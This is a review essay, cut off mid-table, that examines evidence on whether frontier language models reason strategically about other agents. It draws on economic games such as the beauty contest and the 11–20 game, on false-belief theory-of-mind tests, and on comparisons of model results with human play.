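# Do frontier language models reason strategically about other agents? Evidence from economic games and theory-of-mind tests

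## What strategic reasoning is and how games test it

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by forming a belief about what others will do and responding to that belief. The others are doing the same, which makes it harder than ordinary planning. A bidder in an auction, for example, has to predict rivals who are also trying to predict the bidder, while a farmer deciding when to harvest only has to forecast the weather. Game theory is the mathematics of these situations, and for decades economists have tested it by paying volunteers to play small, stylised games. Researchers now put many of the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Part of the motive is practical. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) point out in *LLMs as Strategic Agents* that people already propose or use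 these models for negotiation, trading and policy simulation, where a good choice depends on what somebody else is about to choose.

### A small game, worked through

A game in this sense has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player gains from each combination of actions. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) discusses the example below, which comes from an earlier experiment. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks one of the four rows, Column picks Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

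| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 45, 66 | 82, 31 |
| Upper middle | 22, 14 | 57, 55 |
| Lower middle | 30, 42 | 28, 37 |
| Bottom | 15, 60 | 61, 88 |

If Column picks Left, the payoffs for Row's four options are 45, 22, 30 and 15, so Top is best. If Column picks Right, they are 82, 57, 28 and 61, and Top is best again. Row can choose well without thinking about Column because Top is a dominant strategy, an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other players do.

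Column's best action depends on what Row does. Left pays more against Top (66 to 31), while Right pays more against Bottom (88 to 60). Column therefore needs a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for Row's actions, and then a best response, meaning the action that pays most on average given that belief. If Column is sure that Row will pick either Top or Bottom, Left is the best response whenever Column puts the chance of Top above four in nine. If Column instead has no idea what Row will do and treats all four rows as equally likely, Right is the best response because it pays 52.75 on average, compared with 45.5 for Left.

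But Column can also see Row's payoffs, notice that Top is dominant, and pick Left. Top and Left together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. (Changing alone would cut Row's payoff from 45 to 30 at best, and Column's from 66 to 31.) Camerer and colleagues break the idea of equilibrium into two assumptions, that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that their beliefs are correct. The second is hard for people to meet. In the original experiment, 92% of Row players chose Top, yet 36% of Column players chose Right.

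Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable player, so the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each player picks an action at random with set probabilities.

### Steps of thinking, and beliefs about beliefs

One explanation for why a third of the Column players go wrong is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The standard illustration is a guessing game called the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. Everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The target can't be above 67, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above about 44 makes sense either, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium.

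The level-k model describes players who stop partway through this reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually picking at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player best responds to level 0 and says 33. A level-2 player best responds to level 1 and says 22, and a level-3 player says 15. In symbols, $a^{(k)} = BR(a^{(k-1)})$, where $a^{(k)}$ is the action of a level-k player and $BR$ stands for best response. In the table above, the Column players who chose Right look like level-1 players.

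In the cognitive hierarchy theory proposed by Camerer and colleagues, a player at step k expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower types, in roughly their true proportions, whereas a level-k player assumes that everyone else is exactly one step below. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose only adjustable number is the average number of steps. An average of 1.5 fits human play in many games. With that average, a step-2 player in the guessing game expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33. This player therefore expects an average guess of about 40 and guesses about 27, while a level-2 player would guess 22.

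It can be hard to infer a player's level from their choice, because different levels can lead to the same action. In the payoff table, a Row player picks Top at both level 1 and level 50. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give a worse case. Two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims what level 1 leaves, which is the level-0 bundle again. An observer who sees that claim cannot tell level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that any game used to measure depth of reasoning assign a different action to each level, up to some stated depth.

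Psychologists study the same ability as theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. In the classic test for children, Max puts his chocolate in one box and leaves, and someone moves it to another. A child who says that Max will look in the first box has a first-order theory of mind, because the child attributes to Max a false belief about the world. Second-order theory of mind concerns beliefs about beliefs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as A thinking that B believes something.

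Levels of strategic reasoning correspond only loosely to orders of theory of mind. A level-2 player in the guessing game can reach 22 by thinking "they expect an average of 50", which attributes a belief to other people, or by multiplying 50 by two-thirds twice, without considering what anyone believes.

Van Duijn and colleagues also relay a distinction that matters for games. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. Someone who says that their opponent always plays rock, but then plays scissors, is showing only literal theory of mind, which is all a written quiz can test.

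### How a game becomes a prompt

Language models take in and produce text, so the experimenter describes the game in a prompt. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's prompts set out the rules, the players, the actions open to each, the outcome of every combination, and the objective, which is to win. The model answers in a fixed format so that a program can record the move. The opponent is usually only described in the prompt. The two researchers ran one game with the opponent described as a human, a language model, an expert or the model itself, and in other runs told the model how many steps ahead its opponent thinks.

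The alternative is to show the opponent's behaviour and let the model draw its own conclusions. Zhang and Sarkar use both methods. In one condition, the prompt describes the opponent's depth of reasoning. In the other, the model gets no description but can retrieve 30 of the opponent's past moves. The researchers generated these moves using quantal response, in which moves with higher payoffs are more likely but not certain. The second condition is more realistic, since real opponents seldom say how deeply they reason.

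A language model on its own keeps no memory between calls, so in games with many rounds a program has to put the record of earlier rounds into each new prompt. That prompt contains all the information the model has about its opponent.

Then the experimenter runs the prompt again, often dozens of times, because models produce text by drawing each word from a set of probabilities, and the same prompt can yield different moves. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) lists it among the factors researchers can vary when they use models as subjects, along with the model's size, the numerical precision of its stored parameters, its training to follow instructions, and the framing of the prompt. A hundred runs are a hundred draws from one model under one wording, not responses from a hundred people. Even if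 the results barely vary, a reworded prompt might give a different answer.

Finally, the experimenter decides whether to ask for written reasoning. (Reasoning models, which developers train to write out extended working before they answer, produce it anyway.) The working often contains a stated belief, such as "the other player will probably say 33", so a researcher can check whether the move was a best response to that belief as well as whether it was right. A move can pass one check and fail the other, since it can follow perfectly from a wrong belief or be correct despite a muddled explanation. However, written working may not faithfully record the computation that produced the move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tries to get around this by estimating beliefs from a model's internal activity as well as from its statements, which requires models whose internals researchers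 can inspect.

### Four explanations for one choice

A model playing Column in the earlier payoff table could choose Left, the equilibrium action, by at least four different processes.

A model that picks Left might have recalled the solution from its training text or calculated it with the textbook procedure for finding an equilibrium. It might instead have predicted that Row would see that Top is dominant. It might have a disposition, meaning a standing preference about how things turn out for everyone. For example, a player who mostly wants to finish ahead of Row, and who treats all four rows as equally likely, also picks Left, because Left puts Column 17.5 points ahead on average while Right leaves Column about 4 behind. Fairness and cooperation are dispositions too, and they can produce a generous move regardless of what the other player is expected to do. Or the choice might be a lucky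 error that results from, say, a habit of picking the first option.

Only the second of these is strategic reasoning as used here. A single choice can't distinguish the four, but changing the game can. If Row's payoffs are swapped between Top and Bottom and Column's are left alone, Bottom becomes dominant. A Column player who predicts Row's choice or recomputes the equilibrium then switches to Right. A model that recalls the old answer stays on Left, as does a player who habitually picks the first option or one who wants to finish ahead, since the averages haven't changed. Predicting Row can be distinguished from computing the equilibrium by restoring the original payoffs and showing a history in which Row keeps picking Bottom, even though Top is dominant. The player who predicts Row chooses Right and gets 88, while the equilibrium player stays on Left and gets 60.

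Most of the better experiments use some version of these techniques. Zhang and Sarkar change the numbers in a well-known game so that its published solution is no longer the best answer. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli add a table of payoffs with no story, to rule out recall.

Economists faced the same ambiguity with human players, who may deviate from the equilibrium because they doubt that others are rational or because their own reasoning is limited. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) tried to separate these explanations with a two-player guessing game. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower number wins and 0 is a dominant strategy. Doubts about the opponent's rationality therefore cannot explain a choice above 0.

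### When the equilibrium loses

When a guessing game has many players, a player can have good reason not to choose the equilibrium, because others may not choose it. In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* each invited readers to play the game for a prize. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed the roughly 7,900 entries. The equilibrium was 0 or 1, depending on the contest's rules, but the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7, so every reader who worked out the equilibrium and submitted it lost.

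Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 German entrants whose comments described the reasoning all the way to the equilibrium, and found that 29 had chosen a higher number. These 29 were trying to predict what the other readers would choose, but 19 of them still chose numbers below 10, which was too low. Some entrants did better by running a trial contest of their own first. About half of the 21 who reported doing this chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One ran a trial with 150 people on the internet, got a winning number of 14.81, submitted 14.2 and very nearly won.

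A language model that answered 0 to an accurate description of that contest would match the equilibrium exactly and win nothing. Its answer would be good evidence that it knew the game's solution, but poor evidence that it could predict the other players' guesses. This matters because most evaluations of models rely heavily on the Nash equilibrium as the benchmark, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*. Depth of reasoning has the same weakness as a measure, since a level-10 guess loses when the other players guess at level 2. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that neither equilibrium play nor great depth is enough, and that a test has to examine the player's beliefs, weighing of options and choice separately.

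The equilibrium can still be useful as a forecast. Camerer and colleagues calculated that a player who best responded to equilibrium predictions would have earned more than the average subject in four of five sets of human data, and less in the fifth. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, the average falls towards 0, so a guess of 0 can lose in the first round but be close to right some rounds later.

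Tests of language models start with written theory-of-mind questions, which require the model to make predictions about other agents but not to act on them. One-shot games also require it to choose a move. Games with ordered moves call for backward induction (working out the last move first). Coordination games have several equilibria, so knowing the theory isn't enough to determine what to do. Repeated play against programmed opponents shows whether a model responds to earlier moves, and reworded or newly generated games show how much of a good score came from recall. In long contests against live opponents, the opponents adapt too, so a model's exploitability (how much a best-responding opponent could gain against it) starts to matter.

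## Written tests of theory of mind

Most early work on theory of mind in language models used false-belief stories that psychologists had written for children. The model reads a few sentences and answers a question about one of the characters.

### The false-belief task

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model then completes two sentences. The correct word is "popcorn" in the sentence where Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found, and the correct word is "chocolate" because she has only read the label. A model that answers "popcorn" both times gets the contents of the bag right but attributes to Sam knowledge she doesn't have. The June 2023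 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 completed both sentences correctly in all 1,000 runs.

Answering a false-belief story correctly proves little on its own, since a model that always treated the character's belief as false would do just as well. Kosinski therefore wrote three control versions of each story in which the character's belief is true. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label; in another, the label is correct; and in the third, a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. He also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight. Each version had two sentences to complete, so a model had to get 16 answers right to earn credit for one task. Random guessing between the two words would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

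The full set had 40 tasks. Half were like Sam's, and half were like the story of Max and his chocolate, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch, since the classic stories were probably in the models' training text. Of the 11 models Kosinski tested, the small and old ones solved no tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. The controls greatly lowered the weaker models' scores. Without them, GPT-3-davinci-003 would have scored 60%, so it failed at least one control on two-thirds of the tasks it had seemed to solve.

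In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds. The children's figures come from an earlier analysis of 178 studies, which usually scored more leniently than requiring 16 correct answers out of 16. The comparison is therefore rough and, if anything, biased against GPT-4.

### Adults as the yardstick

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used adults instead, about 50 for each of five tests. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B took each test in 15 separate chats. People and models all scored close to perfect on the ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but worse on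 faux pas.

The faux pas result shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. In one item, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and says they are horrible. The test then asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 was cautious and usually replied that the story didn't say, so it scored below the human sample. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten the human sample on the original question, but its advantage was illusory and probably came from a bias toward saying that characters didn't know things.

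The stories can also involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, which makes them more like games. Suppose John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. John sees this through the window, but Mark doesn't notice him. John believes the cat is in the box, while Mark thinks John believes it is in the basket. The correct answer to "Where does Mark expect John to look?" is therefore "the basket", even though John will look in the box. A poker player is in the same position as John after seeing a rival's card without the rival noticing.

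*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested much deeper nesting. The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words and 140 true-or-false statements about them, half on nested mental states and half on plain facts, with matching lengths. Their numbering includes the thinker's own mental state, so "I think you believe" is order 2, and the statements go up to order 6. Although the paper dates from 2026, the researchers queried the models between February 2023 and January 2024. For comparison, they collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. The table gives the percentage of mental-state statements judged correctly by GPT-4, by Google's Flan-PaLM and by the majority of the people who saw each statement.

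| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw it answered correctly, so the 90% in the human column is the score of a majority vote. The average participant could have scored a good deal lower. The paper's abstract also states that GPT-4 exceeds adults at order 6, but the paper's own statistical test found no significant difference there. GPT-4 and the people reliably differed only at order 5, where the people scored higher.

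GPT-4's score dips at order 4 and then recovers, while the human majority does best at order 5. If depth of nesting were the main difficulty, I would expect scores to fall steadily. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process at order 5. But each order has only 14 statements, each presented in four slightly different ways, so a few awkward statements could produce the same pattern.

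A score alone can mislead, as the study's weaker models show. Google's LaMDA scored 50% by answering "true" to every statement. Its successor PaLM said "true" 73% of the time when the question ended "true or false?" and 47% of the time when it ended "false or true?". The word order didn't affect GPT-4's answers.

### Small changes to the stories

Early claims about the models came before such checks. Bubeck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind", and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists this conclusion with several other reports of success. The best-known objection, also in 2023, came from Tomer Ullman, who altered details in two of Kosinski's stories so that the correct answer would be different. If the bag is transparent, for instance, Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. *Understanding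 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed the original stories but failed many of the altered ones, still attributing the false belief when there was no longer a reason for it.

Kosinski replied that eight altered versions of two tasks can't show how often a model fails in general, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag version because it doesn't understand transparency. The point about sample size is fair, but Ullman was largely right about GPT-3-davinci-003, since its score later fell to 20% under Kosinski's own controls.

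Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to the GPT models and to 757 human participants. The models did badly, but the participants also failed half of the variants. This result is more awkward for Ullman, whose objection assumed that anybody with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether such alterations still mislead reasoning models. They wrote new ones because Ullman's have been public for years and may be in the training text. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude (they don't give the version), running Claude both with and without extended thinking. Their stories include a see-through shoe box with a misleading label, a driver who can't read the road sign, and a man who writes the wrong label himself.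 With half marks for partly right answers, their scores add up to 10 out of 14 for Claude with extended thinking and 7 without it, 9.5 for GPT-5, and 9 each for R1 and Grok-3-mini.

Most of the lost marks come from two stories in which Lin moves a flower that Adu has left behind. In one, she moves it from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and in the other, from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Adu can see the flower when he returns, so the intended answer is that he will look in its new place. The models answered that he would look in the old place, except that GPT-5 earned some half marks on the transparent bag story. In its working on the suitcase story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task".

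De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories require the reader to picture the room. This could explain why the see-through shoe box caused little trouble, since that story is explicit that the contents are visible. But I think the questions are also less clear than they look. In the text, Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a person coming home might well head for the chest before noticing the suitcase. Nobody gave these versions to human readers. Most alterations of Ullman's kind no longer seem to defeat the reasoning models of 2025, and two stories are too few to say much about the exceptions.

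There is more worrying evidence in a larger set of results on slightly older models, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. One of its benchmarks rewords stories of the Max type and scores false beliefs and true beliefs separately. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right and 36% of the true-belief ones. As o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its true-belief score *fell* from 65.5% to 28.5%. A test with only false-belief questions would have recorded a great improvement, when much of the change was a growing tendency to treat characters as mistaken. (The full o1 model doesn't fit this trend. Its true-belief score rose with effort, from 37% to 49%.)

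Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar tendency as a warning sign in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS responding to Kosinski's article. They argue that developers may have trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that such training would make a model infer false beliefs wherever a story has the familiar shape. They suggest that a story with a transparent container would expose this. They also borrow Morgan's Canon from animal research, which recommends explaining behaviour by simpler faculties where possible, though they admit that the rule may lack justification. They ask for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects. Another check would be to train an older model on such tasks. If its scores jumped, patterns in the data would be enough to explain success.

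Kosinski had already answered part of this objection in his article. He argued that a model that has memorised the ending of a similar story still has to adapt it to the controls and the reversed versions, and that children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories. Both sides accept that the ability comes from text written by people who have a theory of mind, but they disagree about how far it must generalise before "pattern recognition" is no longer an adequate description. Among the newer results, the one with the see-through shoe box supports Kosinski's view, and the one with the flower in the transparent bag supports the letter's.

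### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even if a model passed all these tests, including the altered stories, the tests would still leave out the part that matters in an interaction. They introduce a distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. Researchers who test people need only ask for the prediction, because a person who expects rock will normally play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume the same of a language model, and van Duijn and colleagues treat the problem as a "knowing-doing gap".

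To measure it, Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They recorded how often the model predicted that move correctly. They also calculated the model's regret, which is the reward it missed compared with the best possible play against that opponent:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best play in round $t$, $r_t$ is the reward the model got, and $T$ is the number of rounds. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a random player averages a reward of 0 and a regret of 1 per round. Finally, they calculated the regret of a hypothetical player who best responds to the model's own predictions. The table compares three models with a simple learning program that counts what has happened so far.

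| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but chose its own almost at random. Random play could be defended as the game's Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues reply that equilibrium play guards against the worst possible opponent, and that a player could have won a point from this one every round.

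Llama-3 70B Instruct still played poorly when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to do, so the problem was not simply that the prediction was missing from the part of the prompt where the model chose its move. Its regret was 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the simple program, which started out knowing neither the payoffs nor the opponent. Giving the model three worked examples of good reasoning, without revealing the opponent's move, lowered its regret to 0.121, so better prompting closed most of the gap with the program, at least in this game.

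DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a smaller open model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, did slightly better than the simple program (last row of the table). This is the best evidence against the argument. It shows that the gap between knowing and doing isn't a fixed property of language models, and the strongest evidence for the gap comes from models without reasoning training. Riemer and colleagues tested only open models, so their figures don't show whether the leading closed models of the time had this gap. The distilled model also did not do well against every opponent. Against a tit-for-tat-style opponent, whose moves respond to the other player's, its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program.

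Riemer and colleagues draw a different conclusion from that row, which is that neither a good prediction score nor good play implies the other. The distilled model predicted only 63.7% of the moves of an opponent that never changed its move, yet it played against that opponent nearly perfectly. It would have done far worse if it had relied on its stated predictions.

The high prediction scores may not reflect beliefs that the models could have acted on. Writing "rock" after fifty rocks is just continuing a repetitive text, which language models are trained to do. When the researchers had Mixtral reason in writing before it predicted, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 33.5%, about the rate of random guessing. If the original score didn't reflect a usable belief, I think the experiment is weaker evidence that models fail to act on what they know. But it is stronger evidence that the written quiz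 is unreliable, because the same model facing the same opponent can score almost perfectly or no better than chance depending on how it is asked.

Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that a quiz tests the right thing when a person only wants the model's forecast and will make the decision alone.

### From stories to games

A written question can show that a model can form one of the beliefs a game requires. For the Column player in the earlier payoff table, that belief is "Row will see that Top is dominant". A model that can't work out Sam's belief in the popcorn test is unlikely to form that belief by reasoning about Row. The nested questions show that GPT-4 could often track several layers of belief when a sentence laid them out.

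The question about Mark and John specifies whose belief matters and how many layers to consider, whereas a player in the guessing game has to decide without being told whether the others think one step ahead or three. Prompting matters for people too. Street and colleagues note that autistic people often succeed on structured tests when asked directly but struggle to apply the same reasoning spontaneously. The stories also contain everything needed to work out the answer, while contestants in the newspaper contests had to estimate what several thousand readers would send in and then commit to a number. GPT-4's reply that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew about the curtains was a defensible answer, but a reply like that wouldn't help a player who has to choose a move.

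Failing a written test doesn't prove that a model plays badly either, and the distilled DeepSeek model is a counterexample. Questions about beliefs are more useful when the model also has to choose a move. Some experiments infer the model's beliefs about its opponent from its choices alone.

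## One-shot games: how many steps ahead models think

In a one-shot game, players choose simultaneously and play only once, so they can't learn from earlier rounds. An experimenter can sometimes infer a player's belief from their choice. For example, a player who says 22 in the guessing game acts like someone who expects the others to say 33. This inference works only if different beliefs lead to different choices and players best respond to their beliefs. Researchers who test language models mostly use two games in which different beliefs usually lead to different choices.

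### Two games and their steps

In the guessing game, players at levels 0 to 3 choose 50, 33, 22 and 15, and a level 10 player chooses about 0.9. These figures don't account for the player's own number, which also counts towards the average. If ten opponents all choose 50, the number that equals two-thirds of the average is 32.3, so 33 is close enough, but with two opponents it is 28.6.

In the two-player version, players don't need to predict each other's guesses, because the lower number always wins. With guesses of 30 and 10, for example, the target is 13.3, so 10 wins. This version only tests whether a player notices the dominant strategy.

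The other game is the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who isn't thinking about the other player will ask for 20, the largest sure payment, so 20 counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39 and takes one step of reasoning. The best response to 19 is 18, which takes two steps, and the best response to 18 is 17, which takes three.

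A level-1 player asks for 19 even if level-0 players pick at random. Against a random opponent, any request below 20 has a one in ten chance of earning the bonus, which adds 2 to the average payoff. Asking for 19 therefore pays 21 on average, while asking for 18 or 20 pays 20.

The chain of best responses runs down to 11 and then jumps back to 20, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions. In the mixed equilibrium, every number that players use has to pay the same on average, since otherwise they would drop the worse ones. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so the others must pay 20 too. If $q_n$ is the probability that the opponent asks for $n$, then

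$$n + 20\,q_{n+1} = 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_{n+1} = \frac{20-n}{20}.$$

Setting $n$ to 19 gives a 5% chance for 20. Setting it to 18, 17, 16 and 15 gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. These add up to 75%, which leaves 25% for 15. Nobody gains by going lower, because 14 would pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19.

In equilibrium, players would ask for 15 or 16 half the time. Many choices of 17 and 18 therefore suggest that people reason two or three steps and stop, although a single choice of 17 fits either explanation. Asking for 17 can also be a good choice, because it earns more on average than the sure 20 whenever more than 15% of opponents ask for 18.

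### Standard models and reasoning models

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) ran both games on three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Each model answered each version 100 times in separate calls. They then fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the answers to estimate τ, the average number of steps, and did the same with published data from human experiments.

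They also used 16 less famous guessing games from a 2006 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, in which the two players have different ranges and targets. In one of them, player 1 picks a number from 100 to 900 and tries to hit half of player 2's number. Player 2 picks from 100 to 500 and tries to hit one and a half times player 1's number. In the role of player 1, a level-0 player picks 500 on average. A level-1 player expects 300 from player 2 and picks 150. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to want 750 but be limited to 500, and so picks 250. Level-3 and level-4 players pick 112.5 and 187.5, and the equilibrium is 100. Because the picks rise and fall from one level to the next, it doesn't help to remember that more sophisticated players pick low numbers.

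The table shows the estimates of τ. The first four columns are versions of the ordinary guessing game, with 11 players unless stated.

| Player | Target 2/3 | Target 1/2 | Target 4/3 | Target 2/3, two players | 16 unequal games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | not run | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
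| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

In the best-known version, with a target of two-thirds, GPT-4 does about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. When the target changes to half, GPT-4 drops to 0.56, while the Gemini model drops only to 2.12. GPT-4 may have learned what people usually say about the two-thirds game without being able to redo the reasoning for a different fraction.

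Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Before the guessing game, Kader and Lee asked each model 25 times about the rules and about the best number to choose when the others' numbers are known, and all six answered correctly. So the standard models could best respond to a belief when somebody supplied it, and what they lacked was a good belief of their own. (In the 16 unequal games, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly all the best-response questions wrong, and the researchers left them out.)

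With a target of four-thirds, the reasoning runs upwards from 50 to 67 to 89 and then to the equilibrium of 100. Even the reasoning models' estimated depth of reasoning falls to near zero in this version. Kader and Lee suggest this is because the models' training text mostly describes versions that count down. That is plausible, but the estimate from the human data is also near zero, as it was in an earlier human experiment with a target of 1.3, so the upward version may just be harder to think about.

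Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models often match or exceed people. The human estimates are an unreliable benchmark, because they come from different groups of volunteers in different experiments. The estimate for people is 0 in the standard game but 3.01 in a version that leaves the number of players unspecified. Some of the model estimates are also very uncertain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 4.00, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4.23. The 16 unequal games give a better comparison, since the models played the same sequence as the 88 human participants. In those games, o1-preview scores about one step ahead of people and the other two reasoning models score roughly the same as people, although the intervals overlap.

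People clearly reasoned more steps ahead than most models in the 11–20 game. The 108 human participants mostly behaved like level 2 or level 3, while every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking stayed at level 1 or below, or looked random. The level-k estimates put Gemini on a par with people, but its τ is only 1.00 because its answers formed separate clumps, which the cognitive hierarchy model fits badly. Kader and Lee may have underrated some models by classing fairly sophisticated answers as random. They count 16 as level 4 and treat 15 or less as random play, but a player who followed the mixed equilibrium exactly would ask for 15 a quarter of the time.

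Kader and Lee also had each model play ten rounds of the guessing game in a group of copies of itself, and told the players the average after every round. All the models moved towards the equilibrium, and all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached it. Even the standard models improved, but following a falling average takes much less insight than predicting where it will start.

### Checking choices against beliefs

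A high τ doesn't show what a model believed. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tried to separate belief from choice in an experiment with eight models from 2025. In the first part, they supplied the belief by specifying in the prompt how many steps ahead the opponent thinks, and the model had to find the best response. They calculated how far the model's choice fell short of the best possible payoff. They accepted no shortfall in the 11–20 game or in their payoff table without a story, but allowed the number to be 5% off in the guessing game.

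Most of the models could best respond even to opponents who think many steps ahead, and the reasoning models were much more reliable at this than the others. Many of the errors in the guessing game came from multiplying fractions, and widening the tolerance to 10% often removed them. The experiment shows that models can carry out the steps that strategic reasoning requires, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what an opponent will do.

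The researchers then let the models choose their own depth. Most stopped at level 3 or 4, well below the levels they had just shown they could reach, but o3-mini usually went to level 9 and Mistral Small 3.2 usually stopped at level 1. In 37% of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking wrote out more steps than its final answer needed, often because it returned to a shallower level after considering who it was playing against.

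In another set of runs, the prompt named the type of opponent. The table shows the level each model chose most often in the guessing game, where "equilibrium" means the model guessed 0.

| Model | Not specified | A human | A language model | An expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
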